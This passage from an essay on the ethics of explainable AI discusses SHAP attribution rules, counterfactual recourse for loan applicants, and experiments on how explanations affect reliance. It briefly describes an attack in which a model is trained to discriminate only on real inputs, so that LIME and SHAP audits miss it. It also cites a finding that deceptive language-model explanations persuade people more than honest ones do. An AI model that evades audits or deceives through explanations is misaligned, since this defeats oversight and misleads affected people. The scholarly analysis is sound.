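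Under the interventional rule, postcode adds 0.5 in either order and ethnicity adds nothing, so their shares are 0.5 and zero. Under the conditional rule, whichever flag comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has an average share of 0.25.

### The dispute over correlated inputs

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an abstract version of this calculation to argue for the interventional rule. It distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. Learning a person's ethnicity tells us something about their postcode, but typing a different ethnicity into the program doesn't change its output. An attribution meant to explain the program should therefore give ethnicity zero.

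Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional rule. That rule is hard to compute, so they approximated it by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to using the interventional rule. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional rule is the right one, and they warn other researchers against "improving" SHAP by bringing it closer to its original definition.

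Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, had done that. They argue that treating inputs as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. The interventional rule also requires outputs for people who do not exist, such as someone whose postcode flag is 1 and whose ethnicity flag is 0. This is harmless in the example because the model ignores ethnicity, but a complex model may behave strangely on combinations absent from its training data. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues that exploits this weakness. A developer can train a model to discriminate against real people but not on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create, so that the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

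The conditional rule can mislead too. If the lender added a third column that always matched the other two, such as home language, each of the three would get about 0.17, so ethnicity's share would fall by a third even though the model had not changed.

Aas and colleagues also suggest adding up the shares of dependent inputs into one figure for the group. In the example, postcode and ethnicity together get 0.5 under both rules. This removes the disagreement, but the combined figure doesn't show which flag the model uses.

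In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Lundberg, Lee and two co-authors conclude that neither rule is right in general. The interventional rule is better for finding out how a model works, and the conditional rule is better for learning about the world that produced the data. But they recommend the interventional rule for most explanations. Hancox-Li and Kumar object to the loan example used to support this advice, in which applicants change one input to its average while everything else stays fixed. Real applicants often can't do that, because changing one input can change another. Somebody who changes employer to earn more, for instance, starts again at zero years in the job.

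Researchers have proposed other rules that take causes into account. Suppose that, because of segregation, a person's ethnicity affects where they live. The method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) divides each input's effect into a direct and an indirect part. It would give ethnicity 0.25, all of it indirect, because ethnicity affects the output only through the postcode. The asymmetric method drops the symmetry axiom and allows only orders in which causes come before their effects. Combined with the conditional rule, it would give ethnicity the whole 0.5 and postcode nothing. Ethnicity's share can therefore be zero, 0.25 or 0.5 for the same person and model.

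An auditor cannot tell from any of these numbers whether the lender discriminates. It would be a mistake to clear the model because of the zero, since the model separates the two ethnic groups perfectly. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the 0.25 that the model takes ethnicity as an input.

An inspector like the one in *Beyond Demographic Parity* could use the interventional rule to reveal the problem. The postcode share is 0.5 for people with both flags at 1 and −0.5 for people with both at 0, so the inspector could identify everyone's ethnicity from that share alone. This fits the instrumental view quite well, because an investigator who already wants to find indirect discrimination can use an attribution to find it, even if the share for ethnicity is zero.

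### What remains of the uniqueness theorem

Sundararajan and Najmi catalogue the ways researchers have applied the Shapley value to models. The versions differ in how they use the model, the training data and the purpose of the explanation, and they give such different results that Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" as a reason to choose one. The axioms still hold for the value function, but they may fail for the model. In the postcode example, the conditional rule gives ethnicity a share even though the model never reads it. This breaks no axiom, because ethnicity affects *v*.

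Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in medical data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten inputs for each of 442 patients. The model used only three of the inputs, but the conditional rule also gave shares to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it relied on a forbidden input.

When data are very precise, a conditional rule that uses only exact matches can give every input an equal share of the credit. Suppose a bank records income to the cent and time in the job to the day, so that no two applicants share either figure. Either figure then identifies the applicant, so whichever input is considered first is credited with the whole gap between the applicant's score and the average. Averaging over every order of the inputs gives them equal shares. The bank could treat similar figures as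 matches instead, but somebody would have to decide how similar they must be.

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the baseline version and prove a separate uniqueness theorem for it, but the theorem takes the baseline as given. Chen and Guo, who use the method on financial texts, write a neutral sentence as the baseline. In one example, the sentiment of the original sentence differs from that of the neutral one by about 0.98, and the method attributes 0.95 of this to the word "strong". The result seems sensible, but it depends on their judgement of what counts as a neutral sentence.

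Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Integrated gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from the baseline to the case being explained. This method and the baseline Shapley method each satisfy an axiom that the other breaks. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two on the model (*x* + *y*)³. With inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is 216. Integrated gradients divides this into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the baseline Shapley method divides it into 170 and 46.

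Such disagreements are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if the two methods use the same settings. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that rely on attributions, which begins with the model and the exact output being explained.

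Some differences between methods concern what an explanation is. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* compares four ways of making heat maps from a network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. In the simplest method, an explanation is a fact about the model that anyone can calculate. In layer-wise relevance propagation, it is defined as a set of terms that add up to the output. In integrated gradients, an input can be explained only relative to a reference point. Because the underlying technique is much the same, a small change to the code can involve a large change in philosophy, though not necessarily a moral one.

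### Different explanations from the same settings

Even with all of these settings fixed, SHAP may give different answers when it runs again. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ groups, so programs usually work with a random sample of groups and of the background data that fill in missing inputs. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a loan applicant called Alice. In one run, the top three reasons for her refusal are the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run on the same model, they are her savings, her checking account and her credit history. Both runs explain a prediction made with high confidence.

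Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each case, with 100 background records per run, the number SHAP's tutorials commonly use. How well the runs agreed depended heavily on the data. On a large credit dataset, with one type of neural network, the leading reason differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, about German credit and diabetes, the leading reason stayed in first place about 96% to 97% of the time.

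The usual measure of distance between explanations did not detect the problem. It showed almost no differences larger than the researchers' benchmark for random variation, because the inputs' shares had changed only slightly. When several inputs have nearly equal shares, a small change can reorder them. This matters in lending because American lenders have to give refused applicants the principal reasons, and a letter that lists reasons in order doesn't show how close their shares were.

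Hwang and colleagues conclude that evaluating explanations is "a normative choice", because the measure determines which failures people notice. This is true in that somebody has to decide which errors matter. That decision is moral if the errors affect applicants, but perhaps only practical if they affect a developer's chart.

A lender could get more consistent answers by summarising the background data with a small set of typical cases. When Hwang and colleagues tested this with a decision tree on the large credit dataset, 89% of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on the full data by more than the benchmark, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The summary made the explanations more stable, but it also changed what applicants were being compared with.

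Repeating the runs is more honest but takes longer. One set of explanations for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and five sets took five times as long. How many runs are enough depends partly on how much harm a wrong reason would do. Philosophers call this inductive risk, meaning that the evidence people need before they act on a conclusion depends on the consequences of being wrong. If a bank saves money by doing a single run, its applicants bear most of that risk.

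### Does each setting only answer a different question?

Defenders of the instrumental view have a good reply to much of this. Two baselines produce two explanations because they "answer different comparison questions", as Sarpong and Commey put it. Both answers are true, so Sarpong and Commey regard sensitivity to the baseline as correct behaviour, provided that researchers state which baseline they used and do not present the result as the only possible one.

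The reply removes any appearance of contradiction. It also shows that the formula is not biased towards the bank or the applicant, because the shares follow by arithmetic once somebody has specified the question. For a developer looking for a fault in her own model, the choice of value function is purely technical, because she knows what she wants to find out and can ask another question whenever she likes.

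But the reply does not cover Alice's case. The question and the model were the same in both runs, and at least one list of reasons answered the question poorly.

The mathematics also leaves open who should decide which question to answer. A refused applicant usually asks the bank why, and gets one letter. As described earlier, a letter that compares the applicant with the average could be correct in every number and still send them towards the wrong target, which the bank could have foreseen.

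When one true answer would serve the applicant much better than another, and only the bank can choose between them, the choice is partly about how much the applicant's interests count. The bank might have a good reason to give the less useful answer, such as protecting the model from people who want to game it. But that reason would also need a moral defence, because the applicant would have to accept a less useful letter for somebody else's sake.

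A defender can reply that the bank makes this choice and that it isn't built into the tool. That is often true, since SHAP lets users supply their own background data. It is less true when a program compares every applicant with the average by default and the bank never changes the setting.

This doesn't show that the default always favours lenders. If a bank approves nine applicants out of ten, the average applicant will probably pass, and a comparison with the average may be useful to someone who was refused. At the invented bank, the average applicant fails. Anyone claiming that the default favours lenders in ordinary use would have to show that the average applicant typically fails, or that lenders keep the default when it suits them.

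Naming the baseline in the letter would be an easy improvement. Sarpong and Commey's checklist is for researchers, but applicants could use some of the same information. Adding "compared with the average applicant, whom we would also have refused" would at least show applicants how little the letter's list of reasons could help them.

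## What counterfactual explanations assume about a person's options

A counterfactual explanation compares a refused loan applicant with a slightly different version of the same person who would have got the loan, so it doesn't need an average applicant as a baseline. But the tool's builder has to decide which differences count as slight. If the explanation is meant as advice, that decision is partly a judgement about what people can change and how hard they would find it.

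### Finding the nearest successful applicant

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and says that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. For a model *f* and a person with inputs *x*, their program looks for new inputs *x*′ by solving

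min over *x*′, max over *λ*, of *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *y*′ is the score the person needs, and the squared term measures how far the new inputs' score is from it. The distance function *d* measures how far the new inputs are from the person's real ones. The number *λ* sets how much the squared term counts, and the program raises it and searches again until the new score is close enough to *y*′. The result is the closest set of inputs that gets the desired score. Programmers can run this search with the same software that trains a neural network, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the inputs instead.

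Wachter and colleagues designed counterfactual explanations to help people affected by a decision understand it, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better one. They also wanted companies to be able to explain decisions without revealing trade secrets. The method is therefore openly guided by values, but its three aims for affected people can call for different explanations.

Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on law-school data. A small neural network predicted students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admissions test scores and race, and the researchers searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. When they measured the size of a change by ordinary squared distance, one result raised a student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Grades are small numbers, so even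 an absurd change in them counted as small. With a rescaled distance, the same student needed only a higher test score. For Black students, the program also changed their race to white. The change of race would help a student who wanted to contest the model, but not one who wanted to know how to improve.

### Three ways to measure five points

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's typical spread, or median absolute deviation (MAD). To calculate it, one finds the median of an input, measures how far each person is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. The distance function is then

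*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*,

where the sum runs over all the inputs. Adding up plain changes instead of squared ones favours answers that change only a few inputs, which people can read more easily.

The refused applicant, at (3, 2), could gain the 5 missing points from €50,000 more income or from five more years in the job. Suppose the typical spread is 2 units (€20,000) for income and one year for time in the job.

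| Distance function | €50,000 more income | Five more years in the job | Nearest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Divided by typical spread | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 | 5 ÷ 1 = 5 | More income |
| Each income unit counted as twice as hard as a year | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Waiting |

If the builder squared the changes and weighted them equally, the program would return a mixture of €25,000 more income and two and a half more years.

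The typical spread measures how much applicants differ from one another, not how easily any of them could change. Incomes may vary widely because people have different professions. If the bank opened a branch in a town with both very rich and very poor residents, the spread would probably grow, and the program would treat a €50,000 rise as easier for our applicant even though the applicant's life had not changed.

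In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) call the scaling used by Wachter and colleagues "somewhat arbitrary" from the point of view of the person who has to act. They imagine two competing lenders. In one lender's data, a year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in the other's it is equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders might therefore give the same person different advice. Wachter and colleagues offered their scaling only as a first choice, to be refined for each task and group of people.

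As with baselines, the choice can be purely technical for a developer testing a model. But when a bank tells an applicant that the nearest point is the easiest way to get a loan, the choice becomes a claim about that person's life.

### From a changed input to an action

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that builders tend to make. One is that inputs can be compared by their spread. Another is that each change in an input corresponds to something a person can do, and a third is that people have no other goals that the same inputs affect. The fourth is that the model won't change, that moving an input in the recommended direction always helps, and that the only possible outcomes are yes and no.

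In the loan example, suppose a letter truthfully states that the applicant would pass with an income of €80,000 and two years in the job. The applicant finds a new job at that salary, but their time in the job falls to zero. Their new total is 8 points, and the bank refuses them again. Waiting may take less time than the letter suggests. If the applicant's pay rises by €2,500 a year, they will reach 10 points after four years instead of five.

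Methods for causal recourse try to account for such side effects by using a causal model to work out what else a recommended action would change. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and people don't need one to check their files for errors. Correcting a mistyped income, for example, doesn't change how long someone has been in their job. Treating inputs as independent therefore suits an applicant who wants to contest a decision better than one who wants to plan how to get a different one.

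Even a good causal model wouldn't include everything that matters to the applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance and is unlikely to stay just because a lender values long employment. They also point out that a letter about income and debt may not mention time in the job, so the applicant may change jobs without knowing that this counts against them. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant could wait too long.

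Loans can also have different interest rates, so the lender has to decide which loan its advice is for. It could choose the rate that suits the applicant or the one that brings in the most profit.

### Inputs that people cannot change

Most builders of recourse tools exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger or changing race. Researchers call the remaining changes "actionable". Some inputs can change without being directly actionable. People can't simply raise their credit score, for example, but they can repay a debt and wait for the score to rise.

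Excluding fixed inputs makes the advice more useful but can hide discrimination. The bank imagined earlier subtracts 5 points from every woman's total. Without the deduction, a woman with an income of €60,000 and four years in the job would have exactly 10 points, enough for the loan. If the tool holds her sex fixed, it may show that she would get the loan by earning €50,000 more. This is true, but it leaves out the deduction, which she would most want to raise in a complaint.

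*From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022) concludes that recourse is a problem of recommendation, not explanation. A useful recommendation may hide the main reason for a decision, and that reason may not suggest anything the person can do. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) is more critical and argues that the trend towards actionable explanations can lead to "explanation hacking", which undermines the ethical status of those explanations.

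The bank could send the woman both kinds of information, but a tool builder with room for only one has to choose between her interest in getting a loan and her interest in learning how the bank treated her.

### Building in the capability approach

Recourse has an ethical justification of its own. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that it supports trust and people's ability to pursue long-term plans. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to take a better job, and the job to care for a family. To plan that far ahead, people need to be able to get decisions reversed in a range of circumstances, not just by luck on one occasion.

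Sullivan and Verreault-Julien turn to the capability approach for more detailed standards. Amartya Sen developed this approach to assess how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are really free to do and be. Two people with the same resources may have different capabilities because of "conversion factors", such as a disability, discrimination or the climate. An evening course may be a real option for one applicant but not for another who looks after a parent at night, even if both can afford it.

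On this view, a recommendation gives someone recourse only if they are really free to carry it out. A plain causal model can miss limits on that freedom. For example, a woman may be able to get a degree but reject the idea because her community would disapprove. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also distinguish capabilities from preferences, so someone who is free to follow a difficult recommendation but decides against it still had recourse.

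They recommend offering each applicant several options that differ in how long they take and what resources they require, because a lender rarely knows what an applicant is free to do. In a survey they cite, only 16 of 60 recourse algorithms required any diversity among the options. Most researchers also measure diversity with the same kind of distance function they use to find counterfactuals, so a poor function can lead to a poor choice of options too.

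This is a clear case of people building ethics set elsewhere into a tool, much as the instrumental view describes. The value comes from Sen's theory, and an engineer can turn it into a requirement that every letter include a quick option and a slow one. If the resulting tool regularly widens applicants' real choices, it also embodies a value by the tests of Kroes and van de Poel and of Klenk, so both views can be right about it. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien acknowledge that even with Sen's theory, people still need an account of fairness to decide whose burdens are unjust.

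### When advice stops working

A lender may retrain its model while an applicant is still following its advice. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, show that the advice itself can cause the model to change. They imagine a company whose hiring model favours programmers who have a master's degree or are very active on the code-sharing site GitHub. A degree makes people better programmers, whereas activity on GitHub is mostly a sign that they already are. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active, some will use software that posts for them every day. Once activity stops predicting skill, the company retrains its model, which then gives activity no weight, and candidates who followed the advice are rejected again.

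König and colleagues tested this in simulations, including one based on real college grades. In the college simulation, the acceptance rate for people who followed advice from standard counterfactual and causal methods fell by nearly 80% after the model was retrained. The researchers had deliberately made signs of ability easier to change than its causes, so the result shows how badly advice can fail but doesn't estimate how often that happens. Acceptance rates did not fall under a third method, which looks for the easiest action likely to make a person qualified. But they also prove that advice to change causes can fail under some conditions.

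The same could happen at the invented bank. If long employment is only a sign of a reliable borrower, and the bank persuades thousands of applicants to stay in their jobs, time in the job will predict repayment less well. The bank may then give it less weight, and someone who has waited five years may be refused.

This complicates Sullivan and Verreault-Julien's treatment of gaming. They see no problem for users who manipulate a system to get what they value, and regard any objection as made on behalf of others. But those others may include later applicants, or the same user after the model changes.

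Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could agree by contract to honour their advice for a fixed period. This would protect applicants whatever distance function the tool used, and move the risk to the lender. The lender or a regulator would have to decide to do this, because improving the tool's search would not provide the same protection.

### Unequal costs between groups

Recourse can also be harder for some groups than for others. Suppose a bank requires 10 points for approval and refuses half the applicants in each of two groups. Everyone it refuses has 9 points in the first group and 5 in the second. The approval rates are equal, but refused applicants in the second group have to gain five times as many points.

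*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes research on credit and reoffending in which some groups had to change more inputs, and by larger amounts, than others to get a different decision. This happened because of where the model's dividing line fell relative to each group's data, not because of intentional discrimination.

Researchers disagree about what to equalise between groups. Some compare groups' average distance from approval. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, propose criteria that include the side effects of people's actions. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) argues for reducing every group's burden, starting with the worst off, because a lender could close a gap by making approval harder for the group that has less to do.

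Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, provide evidence that the explanation tool contributes to these gaps, which might otherwise be attributed entirely to the model and inequality in society. They combined five credit and income datasets with three types of model and three counterfactual search methods. The type of model made no statistically significant difference to the gaps between groups, but the search method did. A method that copies the nearest successful person in the data placed larger burdens on disadvantaged groups. Cavus and Yardimci attribute this to sparse data, since a group with few examples has fewer successful people nearby to copy. A method that could construct new profiles had gaps near zero in the distance to the counterfactual and in the number of inputs people had to change.

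These results are better evidence that a tool favours some people than a single misleading letter would be, because the researchers varied the search method and found a pattern across datasets. However, they measured distance between profiles, not actual effort, and examined at most 50 people per group in each dataset. Their measure also counted any gap that favoured the disadvantaged group as zero.

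They found that fairer predictions did not guarantee fairer recourse. Giving some training cases more weight, a common way to correct bias, increased the gaps in recourse.

### Can people supply their own costs?

A defender of the instrumental view could answer the problem of distance by proposing that applicants tell the tool what they can change and how hard each change would be. The builder would no longer need to guess, and the values would come from the people who have to live with the advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that most existing methods instead use one cost function for everybody and never update it from feedback.

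Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, tested a version of this idea. In their system, users mark the inputs they can't change and rank or score the others by difficulty. The researchers had no data on real people's preferences, so they generated preferences at random.

Budde and colleagues used simulated loan data with four inputs that applicants could change. An exhaustive search found a realistic way to get a loan for 96% of refused applicants when they could change all four inputs, 54% when each could change only two, and 22% when each could change only one. A faster method based on neural networks found an answer for 84% of people who could change one input, but only 26% of the resulting profiles passed the researchers' plausibility test. Asking people about their limits thus reveals that many have no good option. The researchers also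 found that asking can expose differences between social groups that a shared cost function conceals.

The designer still has to turn the answers into numbers. Budde and colleagues convert a difficulty score *s* into a weight:

*w* = *w*ₘᵢₙ + (*w*ₘₐₓ − *w*ₘᵢₙ) × ((*s* − 1) / (*s*ₘₐₓ − 1))^*α*.

The designer chooses the lowest and highest weights and the exponent *α*, which sets how steeply the weights rise. Suppose the bank also considers savings, and our applicant ranks waiting as easiest, earning more as second and saving more as hardest. If the weights run from 1 to 7 and *α* is 1, earning more gets a weight of 4. Multiplying this by the spread-adjusted distance of 2.5 gives a weighted distance of 10, compared with 5 for waiting, so the program recommends waiting. If *α* is 3, the weight is 1.75 and the weighted distance is about 4.4, so the program recommends earning more, although the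 applicant ranked it as harder than waiting.

Showing applicants several options, or letting them try out changes themselves, would reduce this problem. Barocas and colleagues warn that both could reveal enough about the model for someone to copy it, so lenders may refuse to offer either. The bank could also ask more questions, but to give good advice it might need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans, and it has no general duty to use that knowledge in the applicant's interest. Barocas and colleagues suggest that the law could impose such a duty, like the one a lawyer owes to a client.

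*Follow the Herd* (2026) estimates how hard a change is from what people usually do, without asking questions. It rates difficulty in proportion to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that someone in the applicant's position makes the change. A change that one person in a hundred makes is therefore rated twice as hard as one that one person in ten makes. This may keep advice realistic, but a change can be rare because it is hard or because employers have kept people out. If few women in the data moved into well-paid jobs, the tool might steer other women away from those jobs.

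Asking applicants how hard each change would be for them can thus replace the builder's guess and rule out advice they could never follow. Their answers don't determine whether the letter should mention race or sex, which interest rate it should aim for, or whether the bank must keep its word. Choosing a tool may settle other matters before anyone consults the applicant. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual and shows that nearly all existing tools produce counterfactuals from a single family of types.

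Knowing how much effort and money recourse would take for one applicant also doesn't settle conflicts between applicants. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) considers cases in which many people seek recourse from one provider with limited resources. If the bank has money for 50 more loans and 200 people follow its advice, somebody has to decide who gets the loans.

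## What experiments show about the effects of explanations on people

An explanation can be true and still affect its reader in ways its designer did not expect. Researchers study these effects in controlled experiments, where they randomly divide people into groups, give every group the same cases and AI advice, and show an explanation to only some groups. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the explanation is probably the cause. Researchers can measure what people report, such as trust or a sense of fairness, and what they do, such as how often they follow the advice (reliance) or follow it when it is wrong (overreliance).

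A change in what people report or do doesn't by itself show that a tool favours some values. To find out whether a design favours trust over scrutiny, researchers have to compare it with other designs, measure responses to right and wrong advice separately, and check whether the pattern holds for other people and tasks.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain any answer fluently, even a wrong one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a model's answers to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong.

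Each of the five groups had 25 people. The first saw only the model's answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces before answering, and the third saw the answers with a summary of the trace. For the fourth group, a second model wrote an argument for the answer, and for the fifth, it wrote arguments for and against.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
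|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their data only partly support this. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference comes to about four judgements.

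People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments on both sides. This matters a great deal when the model is wrong half the time, as it was here. If the model were right 95% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did here, they would judge correctly in about 72% of cases with the one-sided argument and 67% with both sides. People would probably behave differently with a model that accurate, but a format that encourages trust is not always worse.

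*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles made a meaningful difference to participants' accuracy.

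Even the neutral explanation made people follow the prediction more often than the prediction alone did. Much of the increase in reliance across the explanation groups came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

A designer can also train a model to produce explanations that improve people's decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, began by collecting 21,263 judgements from 2,452 volunteers on whether a person or an AI system had written a short text. With tips from leading language models on what to look for in each text, people were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The tips tended to highlight signs of human authorship regardless of who or what had written the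 text.

Shu and colleagues then trained a program to predict how readers would respond to a tip, and used its predictions to retrain a language model. The language model's reward for each tip was mainly log *q*, where *q* is the predicted probability that a reader decides correctly. In a new randomised experiment, people who saw the resulting tips were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points better than with the alternatives, which included tips from a model trained on human preferences. The method also helped people guess which party a political speech came from.

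Someone could dispute some of the choices in this reward on moral grounds. Because of the logarithm, a fall in *q* from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the reward about three times as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.7, so the training gives priority to cases where readers are most likely to go wrong. The reward also penalizes both kinds of mistake equally. If a school used the system, wrongly accusing a student of using AI would count the same as failing to catch one who had.

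### When people can check the advice

Buijsman describes two experiments showing that an accurate model can still lead to poor decisions. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without help. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right only 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters assessing 44 job candidates. Recruiters who had a system with 85% accuracy did worse and put in less effort than those who had one with 75% accuracy.

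*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that experiments have generally failed to confirm that explanations help with these two problems, which they could in principle do by showing people when to trust a system and when to double-check it. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) adds that explanations may make people more confident and the system seem more useful without improving decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the findings on reliance as conflicting.

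The results are more encouraging when an explanation makes the advice easier to check. Buijsman credits task-specific explanations with reducing overreliance, including some that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested in 2023. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, a chatbot helped people solve reasoning puzzles. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations. When the chatbot began to make more mistakes, the answers-only group kept relying on it as much as before, and their performance suffered.

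Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the same kind of explanation can be useless for one task and very helpful for another. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI system's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, either prose or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

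Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with advice that was right six times out of ten. Those who saw only the advice answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, while those who also saw a language model's explanation answered 72.5% correctly. The explanation helped people both accept right advice (89.2% of it, up from 62.5%) and correct wrong advice (47.5%, up from 27.5%).

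The results probably differ because readers can check a written argument against the wording of a logic question, whereas a verbal description of a visual pattern is hard to check. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even so, this is good evidence that fluent explanations don't always lead people to trust more and scrutinize less.

### Does the explanation have to be accurate?

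Part of an explanation's effect seems to come from its mere presence. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues tested "placebic" explanations, which contain no information about the system, and found that people might trust them about as much as real ones. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one explanation, and so had nothing to compare it with, rated language-model answers as equally trustworthy whether or not the explanation was faithful.

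Inaccurate explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, which found that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

Palod and colleagues' study gives a further warning. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI system had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided arguments, which were written afterwards by a different model that had taken no part in reaching the answer. They gave the lowest ratings to the reasoning traces, which the answering model had itself produced, though researchers doubt that such traces faithfully describe a model's computation.

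The form of an explanation matters as well as its accuracy. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Readers who see an inconsistency have a reason to check the answer, and links to sources give them a way to do it.

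### Perceived fairness and fair decisions

Early experiments on fairness asked people what they thought of a system. In 2018 Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation by how just each made a decision seem, and found that none was clearly best. Dodge and colleagues studied the same styles in 2019. As Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) report in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, explanations of single cases, such as the outcomes of similar people, helped participants notice differences in treatment. Descriptions of how each input affected decisions made the system seem fairer.

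A system can seem fair without being fair, so later researchers also measured decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Two models gave the same advice on all 14 biographies, but one used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". Two groups of participants saw the most important words highlighted by the tool LIME, and a third group saw no highlighting.

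The advice was wrong in six cases, always in line with a stereotype: it classed three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Highlighting did not help people correct these mistakes. They were right 59.5% of the time without it, 56.9% with the job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with the gendered words highlighted, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

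But the highlighting did change which advice people rejected. Those who saw gendered words highlighted rejected stereotyped advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, that overall they rejected advice 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. Without highlighting, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 points more often than they did male professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

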